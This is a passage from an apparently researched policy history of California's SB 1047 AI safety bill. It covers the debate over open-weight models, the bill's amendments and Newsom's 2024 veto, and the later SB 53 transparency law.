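California's legislature was already debating open models while NTIA collected its comments. On 7 February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make the developers of very large AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May and the Assembly approved an amended version that summer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Supporters of open models had written to Washington about restrictions that nobody had yet drafted, but in California they were responding to an actual bill, so their claims can be compared with its wording at the time.

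### What the bill required

When the first objections appeared in May, the bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, or with enough computing power that it could be expected to perform as well as such a model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a version of 5 June that also shows the May wording, drops the performance test and covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26 operations, so the bill covered only future models.

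Before training a covered model, a developer had to guard the weights against theft, be able to shut the model down promptly, and write a safety protocol with tests for "hazardous capabilities". These included helping somebody make a biological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, or carry out cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. This was close to a marginal-risk test, although the baseline was having no covered model at all, rather than having closed competitors' models.

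The bill applied the same rules to open and closed models, but some rules were harder for open developers to meet. Tests had to account for what outside experts could make a model do by fine-tuning it. The developer had to withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained that somebody could use it, "or a derivative model based on it", to cause one of these harms. Since nobody can recall published weights, an open developer had to get its safeguards right before release.

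The bill required a senior executive to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and it allowed the state's attorney general to sue. In the committee's version of 18 June, fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, similar to what LAION had asked the EU for a year earlier.

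### Start-ups, investors and trade groups

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and university laboratories that IBM and Meta launched, first objected publicly in May. Its members thought the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make everyone more dependent on proprietary ones. Meta had a stake in the bill as the developer of Llama. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, warned in a letter to lawmakers, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

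In June a coalition of organisations and individuals wrote to Wiener and the legislature, wrongly claiming that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused" before training them (International Center for Law & Economics, 2024). The signatories were describing the "limited duty exemption", which let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying in advance that a model would be harmless. The exemption was optional, and the text of 5 June required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. However, the committee's staff found it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that didn't yet exist, and the committee removed the exemption on 18 June. According to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, the signatories wanted Wiener to change the bill substantially or withdraw it.

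Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Garry Tan ran, organised the next letter, which Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported on 24 June. More than 140 start-ups signed it, according to From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill. They told the chairs of two Assembly committees that developers might go to jail, that companies would leave the state, and that a "kill switch" could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". They also said the bill was so vague that its terms would be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

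Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind the November 2023 letter to Biden, set up a campaign website against the bill. On 2 August its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent Wiener a 14-page letter. It has one signatory but is by far the most detailed of the opponents' texts. In it, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) discloses that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones.

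The bill's supporters repeatedly said that companies could not escape it by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in California. Ramaswamy was right on this point and they were wrong, because the definitions of "developer" and "person" in the June text mention no connection with the state. But Ramaswamy's conclusion that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that developers could avoid it by leaving.

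On 28 August, as the Assembly prepared to vote, eight groups published a letter asking Newsom for a veto. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists the R Street Institute and Engine among them, both of which had signed the letter to Raimondo in March. According to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, one technical objection was that the bill measured the cost of training at the "average market price" of cloud computing, which the groups thought would be difficult or impossible to determine.

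Few of the open-model groups appear in the official file from the stage when the bill was easiest to change. The committee's analysis of 18 June lists 39 organisations in support, including the bill's three sponsors, and 19 opposed. The opponents were mostly business associations, some with little connection to AI, such as the California Land Title Association. Neither list includes the AI Alliance, Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla or Hugging Face. Staff took the complaint about open-source shutdowns from the California Chamber of Commerce, which they quoted at length. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group some of whose staff had signed Mozilla's 2023 statement, registered its support on condition that the legislature amend the bill.

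### Academics, Mozilla and members of Congress

A group of AI researchers published a statement opposing the bill in early August. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) reports that professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses signed it. The signatories from Stanford and the University of Southern California were all postdoctoral researchers and students. The signatories expected the bill to have "broad negative consequences" and only "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". They worried that developers would release fewer open models for them to study, and they thought the bill's concessions to open-weight models would not protect those models for long. They also doubted that anyone could forecast AI risks or assess dangerous capabilities scientifically.

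The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made similar points that week in an opinion article for Fortune. The Chamber publicised it alongside the researchers' statement, and politicians and founders repeated several of its claims.

The letter that Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent to Wiener on 8 August was much milder. They supported the bill's goals, thanked Wiener's team for listening, and saw "significant room" to improve the bill so that it would not harm the open-source community. They did not ask for a veto, although Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) lists Mozilla among the critics who had urged one. After the veto, Mozilla's Mark Surman told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out anyone building on open source, from Meta to academics and non-profits, but that California could still become a leader in regulating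 AI.

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. Eight days later, before the Assembly had voted, she and seven other House Democrats from the state (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) asked Newsom for a veto. They thought methods for measuring AI risk were "still in their infancy" and that the bill concentrated on extreme scenarios while neglecting harms such as disinformation and deepfakes. The second objection has some force for open models, because the clearest harm NTIA had found came from small image generators, which SB 1047 would not have covered.

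On 19 August, after another round of amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) urged the speaker of the Assembly not to approve the bill. They praised the changes and supported CalCompute and whistleblower protections. But they argued that Californians could still download a dangerous model published by a developer in another state, so the bill would do little to stop anyone from making a weapon. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools that weapon-makers need, much as Bommasani and colleagues had recommended.

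Lofgren and Eshoo also claimed that openness is critical to the transparency and safety of AI, citing only Mozilla's October 2023 statement in a footnote. That statement had reached lawmakers, at least as a citation, but it was weak support for a claim about safety.

### The September letter to Newsom

After the bill reached Newsom's desk, opponents collected individual signatures for *Open Letter*, which called for a veto. The letter is short and quotes no clause of the bill. The signatories warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and asked for regulation "grounded in evidence". The page lists 228 entries, but at least four people appear twice. About 80 entries belong to founders or chief executives, and about 20 list a university.

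The signatories' affiliations show a good deal of commercial interest. Seven signatories worked for Black Forest Labs, an image-model company whose chief executive, Robin Rombach, had also signed LAION's letter in April 2023. Three were from Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm, and three from Meta. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, without mentioning that he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. These ties don't make the signatories wrong, and people who build on open models are well placed to judge the harm of losing them. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, explained that open-source developers depend on models trained by large organisations, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organisations to publish the weights.

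Many of the campaign's organisers had worked together on earlier letters. In *A victory for innovation and open source*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng credits Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz with organising "significant community efforts" and Tan with mobilising Y Combinator. Ng also thanks LeCun, Li, Hugging Face's chief executive Clément Delangue, and Chris Lengerich, who published a legal analysis of the bill. Lengerich signed the September letter, and his organisation, Context Fund, was one of the eight groups that wrote to Newsom in August.

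### Letters in support of the bill

In the best-known letter for the bill, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and the leaders of both chambers on 7 August that SB 1047 was "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Stuart Russell co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig founded Creative Commons, one of the groups behind the July 2023 paper on the AI Act. The four professors argued that the bill required no licence, relied on companies' own risk assessments, and did not make developers strictly liable for a catastrophe, meaning liable even without fault. They thought some catastrophic risks might emerge within years.

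The professors answered the objections about innovation and start-ups but never mentioned open models. This was a serious omission, because their opponents all objected to the bill's effect on open releases.

On 9 September around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They believed that the most powerful models might soon help people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for this. Current OpenAI employees signed even though their employer opposed the bill. Hinton, who had already signed the professors' letter, signed this statement too.

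Five advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and Accountable Tech, also asked Newsom to sign. Their letter, described in the Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047*, repeats the professors' phrase "remarkably light-touch". The bill's sponsors later counted more than 70 academics, 180 artists and 100 youth leaders among its supporters, along with several large unions, according to a press release quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Some people appear in more than one of these groups, as with the opponents' totals.

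Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, went through the two firms' claims on 1 July and complained that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill. He replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, answered the eight House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight*, in which Gandhi found it surprising that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" over AI should obstruct a state that was trying to act.

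### How the opponents' claims compare with the text

#### Liability for other people's misuse

In a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren told Wiener that the bill would discourage open releases by making the original developer liable for "a party misusing their technology downstream". She was broadly right, because the bill's June version, which Ramaswamy was still quoting in August, required the original developer to take most modified copies into account when deciding whether a release was safe.

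| What somebody does with a released covered model | Who has to answer for the result |
|---|---|
| Copies it unchanged | The original developer |
| Combines it with other software | The original developer |
| Removes its safeguards without fine-tuning | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes it with less than 3 × 10^25 operations | The original developer |
| Fine-tunes it with that amount or more | Whoever did the fine-tuning |

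The committee's own staff doubted that developers could meet this standard. Fine-tuning would have shifted responsibility to whoever did it only if it used nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". Yet OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of words). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. Somebody could therefore change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to make them responsible for it. The committee responded by letting a new state body adjust the threshold from 2027.

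Other opponents exaggerated developers' liability under the bill. The Chamber of Commerce claimed that developers would be liable for failing to block "any and all conceivable uses" of a model. The bill applied only to mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and similarly serious harms, and it required reasonable safeguards rather than perfect ones.

Wiener made the liability sound narrower than it was. He told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the June version also allowed the attorney general to act against an imminent threat to public safety. His stronger point was that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary law. Ramaswamy replied that contracts often prevent such claims, but the ruling he cited concerns purely financial losses and has little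 bearing on a disaster that kills people.

The main disagreement is about what should happen to a very capable model whose safeguards strangers can remove. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model openly unless they could make it reasonably safe against modification. Surman compared this to banning raw materials because somebody might make something dangerous out of them. People who worry about irreversible releases would say that the bill was meant to do this, and that it would apply only when the possible harm was catastrophic.

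#### A shutdown that open models cannot perform

This claim was reasonable in May but out of date by the end of June. The May text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession of "a person". Read literally, this could include a stranger's laptop. The version of 5 June narrowed the phrase to computers belonging to the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and added an exception for models under certain licences, which the Chamber of Commerce found very hard to interpret.

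On 18 June the committee limited the duty further, to the model itself and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". The definition of a derivative included unmodified copies, so the duty no longer covered a copy on somebody else's machine. The staff added that developers could build the shutdown into their hardware rather than the model, so downloaded models would not contain a kill switch.

Press reports of Y Combinator's "de facto ban" letter appeared six days later. Li and Lofgren repeated the objection in August, more than a month after Wiener explained the change in his public reply. Ramaswamy defended the objection by pointing out that the phrase "a covered model" included no mention of control, unlike the wording on derivatives. He overlooked the rule that a copy is itself a derivative.

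Ramaswamy also noted that start-ups could suddenly lose a model they relied on if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. The concern was fair but applied mainly to customers of closed models, because a start-up running its own downloaded copy would have been much less exposed.

#### Prison for perjury

Signatories of Y Combinator's letter falsely claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill required a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means deliberately lying under oath, and Wiener pointed out that a wrong prediction made in good faith is not a lie. Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct".

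Ramaswamy made a better argument about how executives would behave. They would have to swear to statements about the size of hypothetical harms, so their lawyers would probably advise them to list every risk they could think of. This would make the certificates less informative. Start-ups would also pay more for this advice, relative to their size, than companies with large legal departments. But he wrongly suggested that developers had to certify their products before selling them, when the June version gave them until 30 days after release.

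#### Damage to academic research

Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. She and the University of California signatories worried mainly about an indirect effect, that companies such as Meta would stop publishing models for academics to study. The bill would have imposed new duties on universities only if they trained a model costing more than $100 million, which none could afford, and CalCompute would have given researchers more computing power.

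SB 1047 could have restricted researchers' access to open models, but not immediately. Every open model available in 2024 fell below the bill's threshold, so researchers could have kept using all of them. They might have lost access to later, larger models if a developer could not show that releasing the weights was reasonably safe. Nobody could tell from the bill how often that would happen. The signatories, who said the protection for open-weight models was only "near-term", described the problem more accurately than Li did.

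#### Small firms caught by the rules

In May this was a sensible worry, because the bill still covered any model that matched the performance of one trained with 10^26 operations. As training became more efficient, small companies would eventually have built such models cheaply. The $100 million minimum removed most of the problem on 5 June, before Y Combinator's letter appeared.

Ramaswamy still called the minimum "largely meaningless", since many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million. But the minimum applied to the cost of the computing power for a single model, not to a company's total funding. He also named three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, that had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That was the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, and no covered model existed. None of his three examples would have fallen under the bill. Wiener erred in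 the other direction when he assured founders that start-ups were not covered. Bengio and colleagues wrote more carefully that the cost was out of reach "for all but the largest startups".

Ramaswamy also claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". The bill's definition of a developer contradicts this. A firm that fine-tuned a model lightly had no duties of its own because the original developer remained responsible, the arrangement Lofgren and Surman objected to. Moving responsibility to whoever modified the model would have pleased large open-weight developers such as Meta, but it would have burdened the small firms that the signatories wanted to protect.

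Ramaswamy's objection to the rules after 2027 was stronger. The new state body could then change the amount of fine-tuning that made somebody a developer, and the June version of the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The body had to follow the scientific evidence and consult the open-source community, so he was wrong to call its discretion "unchecked". But a start-up planning to build on a very large open model could not have known in 2024 whether it would have to meet all of a developer's duties three years later.

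## SB 1047's amendments and veto, and the California bills that followed

The California Legislature published ten amended versions of SB 1047 between 20 March and 22 August 2024. It had published five by 16 May, when the campaign for open models had barely begun. The bill's rules on open models then changed mainly through three sets of amendments: Wiener's of 5 June, the privacy committee's of 18 June, and a last large set that the appropriations committee approved on 15 August.

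### The June amendments

Wiener signalled the first changes on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that he had met many people from open-source projects, start-ups and universities since the bill began attracting attention online. He was considering new definitions of covered and derivative models. He also stated that developers no longer had to be able to shut a model down once they had released it openly, though the bill's wording in May did not clearly support this.

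Developers of open models wanted this written into the bill, since a court would apply the text rather than the author's description of it. The AI Alliance complained in an open letter that companies have little or no control over a model after somebody downloads it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The amendments of 5 June and 18 June limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.

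The other June change for open models concerned fine-tuning. Until then, a modified model counted as a derivative of the original unless someone had trained it entirely independently, so Meta might have had to answer for a version of Llama that another company had retrained at great expense. On 5 June Wiener amended the bill so that anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original became responsible for the result. Two weeks later the committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. For the smallest models the bill covered, the two rules were almost the same. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, responsibility would have passed to the fine-tuner at 3% of the original computing power instead of 25%, which was better for the original developer.

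Some of the bill's supporters wanted this change too. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the 25% rule a "very welcome" fix and noted that it closely resembled one he had suggested. He was much less happy about the new $100 million minimum training cost. Rough estimates already put the cost of 10^26 operations at between $70 million and $110 million, and computing prices were falling, so the bill would cover fewer models of a given size every year. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes the senator's reason for the minimum: "We're not looking to cover startups."

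Mowshowitz also thought the shutdown amendment defeated its own purpose, because it exempted the very models that nobody could shut down. The duty to report safety incidents now ended at the same point, so the original developer did not have to report an incident involving a copy of the weights made by someone else. These criticisms are fair, and they show that open developers had won a real concession.

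The best-known letters cannot have caused the June changes, because they came later. Press reports of Y Combinator's letter appeared on 24 June, and Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and the members of Congress all wrote in August. The AI Alliance's objections came early enough to have influenced the changes, but so did the meetings Wiener described, a wave of social media posts and suggestions from the bill's supporters. In August Wiener told TechCrunch that he had made the earlier changes to suit "the unique needs of the open-source community", but he did not name any letter.

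### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

One letter, from a developer of closed models, can be matched closely to changes in the bill. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024), the company behind Claude, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. It did not support the bill as it stood but said it would if the legislature made all the changes it listed. It mainly objected that the state would enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred, when nobody yet knew which standards worked. It wanted companies to publish their own safety plans and face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

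| Change | Adopted | Who had asked for it or complained | Whom Wiener credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown limited to copies the developer controls | 5 and 18 June | AI Alliance and other supporters of open models | The open-source community |
| Minimum training cost of $100 million | 5 June | Start-ups and academics | Start-ups and academics who had raised concerns |
| Computing threshold for fine-tuned models | 5 and 18 June | Open-model developers; some supporters of the bill | The open-source community |
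| Minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuned models | 15 August | Anthropic; Andreessen Horowitz had criticised the lack of a fixed limit | Anthropic and others in the industry |
| No penalty of perjury | 15 August | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | Anthropic and others in the industry |
| No new Frontier Model Division | 15 August | Anthropic | Anthropic and others in the industry |
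| "Reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" | 15 August | Anthropic | Anthropic and others in the industry |

Wiener believed the August amendments addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", as Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reports. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, also credits conversations with academics and open-source developers.

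The new minimum for fine-tuning meant that nobody who spent less than $10 million modifying a covered model could become its "developer", and no state agency could lower that figure. This would have made little difference at first, because if 10^26 operations cost between $70 million and $110 million, reaching the existing threshold of 3 × 10^25 cost roughly $21 million to $33 million. The minimum would have mattered later if computing became cheaper or the state lowered the computing threshold after 2027. It therefore answered Ramaswamy's best objection, that a start-up could not know what its duties would be in three years.

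Anthropic had proposed a minimum of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, which would have been $100 million for a $1 billion model. Wiener adopted the $10 million figure without the percentage. This helped companies that release very large open models, because responsibility could pass sooner to whoever modified them, but it was less helpful to the firms modifying them.

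The amendments removed the penalty of perjury, which ended the argument over whether developers could go to prison. The bill still required developers to submit statements of compliance, now to the attorney general, and California's existing law on filing false documents still applied. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have supervised developers, and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. The board that would oversee this work grew from five members to nine.

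The new standard of care mattered more for open releases. The old wording required a developer to provide reasonable assurance that its model, and the derivatives it was responsible for, did not pose an unreasonable risk. The new wording required the developer to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation, and a court could consider the quality of its safety plan. Calvin adds that a developer would be liable only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. If an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible. This brought the bill closer to the marginal-risk test that supporters of open models had been recommending since 2023.

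Anthropic's letter probably caused several of these changes. The bill's new wording and the $10 million figure match its requests, the amendments followed 23 days later, and Wiener named the company. But some of the August changes had other origins. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already recorded a commitment to move CalCompute, the public computing cluster, into the state's university system. Wiener had also promised then to keep working on enforcement. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote only a week before the amendments, so their letter could at most have supported changes already under discussion.

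Anthropic, which was not speaking for open developers, wanted a company with an inadequate safety plan to share liability even if someone else helped cause the catastrophe. It reasoned that a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack, whereas a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help. The argument is weaker for open models, because users can remove the refusals, which leaves the developer in much the same position as the laptop manufacturer.

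#### The objection that remained

The amendments did not satisfy the critics who cared most about open models. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI thought they were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source communities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Meta's Kevin McKinley had told the newspaper a week earlier that SB 1047 was very hard to fix by editing. The R Street Institute and its co-signatories, who wrote to Newsom at the end of August, acknowledged that Wiener had made the changes in good faith but still thought that regulating the development of models was a fundamental mistake.

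The amendments also left the complaint about cheap fine-tuning unresolved, since a developer still had to take reasonable care over versions that other people had lightly modified. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* had pointed out that Meta probably couldn't stop people from removing Llama's refusals, so the only way to comply might be to keep the weights private. Mowshowitz replied that if the bill stopped such a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped", a disagreement that adjusting the thresholds could not have settled.

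Anthropic became more favorable to the bill. In a second letter, in August, it wrote that SB 1047 could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, though it still disliked the auditing and guidance powers that the Government Operations Agency had inherited. It had also tried and failed to have the rules for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power removed.

### The votes and the veto message

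The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 votes to 9. In May, only one senator had voted against a much stricter version. The campaign may have made the bill more controversial even as Wiener removed much of what its opponents complained about. However, seven senators had not voted in May, and some of them may already have had doubts. Overriding a veto takes 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

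Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

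Newsom rejected several of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted". He also thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

The veto message never mentions open source, open weights, fine-tuning or derivative models. Its point about deployment resembles the request LAION had made to the European Parliament a year earlier, to regulate applications rather than models. But its point about small models fits poorly with the signatories' interests, because a law that followed Newsom's reasoning might have covered open models too small for SB 1047. Without a cost threshold, it could also have applied to the start-ups that had asked him for the veto.

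On 17 September, Newsom nevertheless told a Salesforce conference that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as Fortune (2024) reports. The September *Open Letter* had warned of "a downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. It was collecting signatures by 16 September, so it could have influenced him. But lawyers and lobbyists often use the phrase, and opponents had been making the same complaint since May. The letter also flatters Newsom by repeating his own claims about California's lead in technology, so the same theme in his veto message is not evidence that the letter influenced him.

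### Who persuaded Newsom

#### Members of Congress

The wording of Newsom's veto message is closest to that of Zoe Lofgren's letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. Lofgren supported AI rules that would "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words to praise the work of the federal government's AI Safety Institute. She called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy", and he said the same of AI itself. Both complained that the bill lacked a basis in evidence. Officials often share stock phrases, and Newsom's staff may have found these elsewhere, but no letter from the open-model campaign matches the message as closely.

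If Lofgren did influence the veto message, open models may have played an indirect part. Her letter, which also objected to the bill's effect on open releases, cites NTIA's July 2024 report and the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. On 15 August, she and seven colleagues sent Newsom a letter arguing that developers cannot reasonably control everything users do with their products. Roll Call quotes them as adding that trying to guarantee certain outcomes would undermine users' rights, including privacy. The research behind the earlier letters to Washington therefore reached Sacramento mostly through members of Congress and their expert staff.

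Newsom also had political reasons to listen to them. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed the bill, according to KQED, as did London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. Opposition from senior members of his own party made a veto much easier to defend than opposition from technology companies alone would have. Lofgren and Eshoo had also argued that states should leave this subject to the federal government, but Newsom declined to do so.

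#### Large companies

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI asked for federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws" (quoted in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his bill, but he expected that getting one would be "an uphill fight".

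Google and OpenAI earned their AI revenue mainly from closed models, so they had reasons other than open weights to oppose the bill. Their opposition also weakens the claim that large companies wanted such rules to hold back smaller competitors. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had signed an agreement with the chip maker Nvidia that August. Both facts show that he valued the industry, but not which companies, if any, changed his mind.

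#### The governor's own politics

Newsom may not have needed much persuading. A union leader told the Los Angeles Times that the governor's favourite word was "innovation". The newspaper's *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) also reports that he told the Salesforce conference, "I want to maintain our dominance. I want to maintain our innovation." He was speaking with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child.

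Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that session, on subjects such as deepfakes, labelling and the disclosure of training data, so he was not opposed to regulating AI in general. Those bills dealt with specific, familiar problems, whereas SB 1047 dealt with disasters that had not happened. This pattern fits the reasons he gave in the veto message, so he would probably have doubted the bill even without the letters.

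The September signatories got the veto they asked for, but the campaign for open models probably made that decision easier without being necessary for it. The remark at Salesforce shows that the governor knew about the signatories' main concern, but he left it out of his formal reasons. Members of Congress and several of the largest AI companies also wanted a veto, and his own record pointed towards one.

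### The governor's advisers and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on regulating the most advanced models. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, who heads UC Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had been one of the bill's most prominent critics. CalChamber's *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* summarises her view that its restrictions on open-source development would harm the whole country. She had also founded World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

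The group published its report on 17 June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the December 2023 paper on open models and marginal risk, was one of its main writers. People who had argued for openness now had a formal part in designing the rules, which gave them more influence than signing a letter had. The group still recommended some regulation of developers. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, its recommendations led to the main provisions of his next bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

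Wiener had already introduced SB 53 when the report came out. The Senate had passed it by 37 votes to 0, but the bill then dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute. He added the duties to publish and report in July, so the vote is not fairly comparable with the 32 votes to 1 for SB 1047. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Question for an open developer | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
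|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Does it forbid some releases? | Yes, if there is an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | No, but a large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Must the developer be able to shut the model down? | Yes, for copies it controls | No |
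| Is the original developer liable for harm from modified versions? | Sometimes, if other people's fine-tuning was below the threshold | It creates no such liability |
| Does it provide for public computing? | Yes, through CalCompute | Yes, through CalCompute |

SB 53 has no general exemption for open models, so a company as large as Meta must publish a safety plan for a covered model whether or not it releases the weights. But the law leaves out the provisions that open developers had objected to most. Wiener designed it to spare start-ups and researchers who fine-tune or use other people's models, according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. University groups and non-profits fall far below the revenue threshold, so SB 53 is more lenient for them than the EU's AI Act, which requires even a small open developer to summarise its training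 data.

Because it is so lenient, SB 53 does little about the danger that worried SB 1047's supporters. A developer can publish the weights of a model that strangers could make dangerous, if it has described its approach to the risk honestly and followed its own plan. Supporters of disclosure can answer that outsiders will at least be able to see a weak plan and criticise it before a disaster.

The law also resembles what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. The company wanted developers to choose the content of their safety plans and publish them, and the state to punish mainly false statements and failures to follow the plans. It asked for 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, and SB 53 generally allows 15 days. SB 53 does not include the liability for catastrophes that was the core of Anthropic's proposal. In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back the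 bill (KQED, 2025).

Not all of the earlier opponents changed their position. Chamber of Progress, which had published the August 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, also lobbied against SB 53. But the debate had moved away from open models because SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not hold developers responsible for what other people did with their weights. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* indicates how much Wiener had conceded since 2024.

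### Rules for sites that host models

Wicks, who had received Anthropic's letter, wrote two bills that took a different approach to generative models. One, AB 3211, would have required developers to mark AI-generated content so that people could identify it. The Assembly passed it in 2024, but it died in the Senate at the end of the session.

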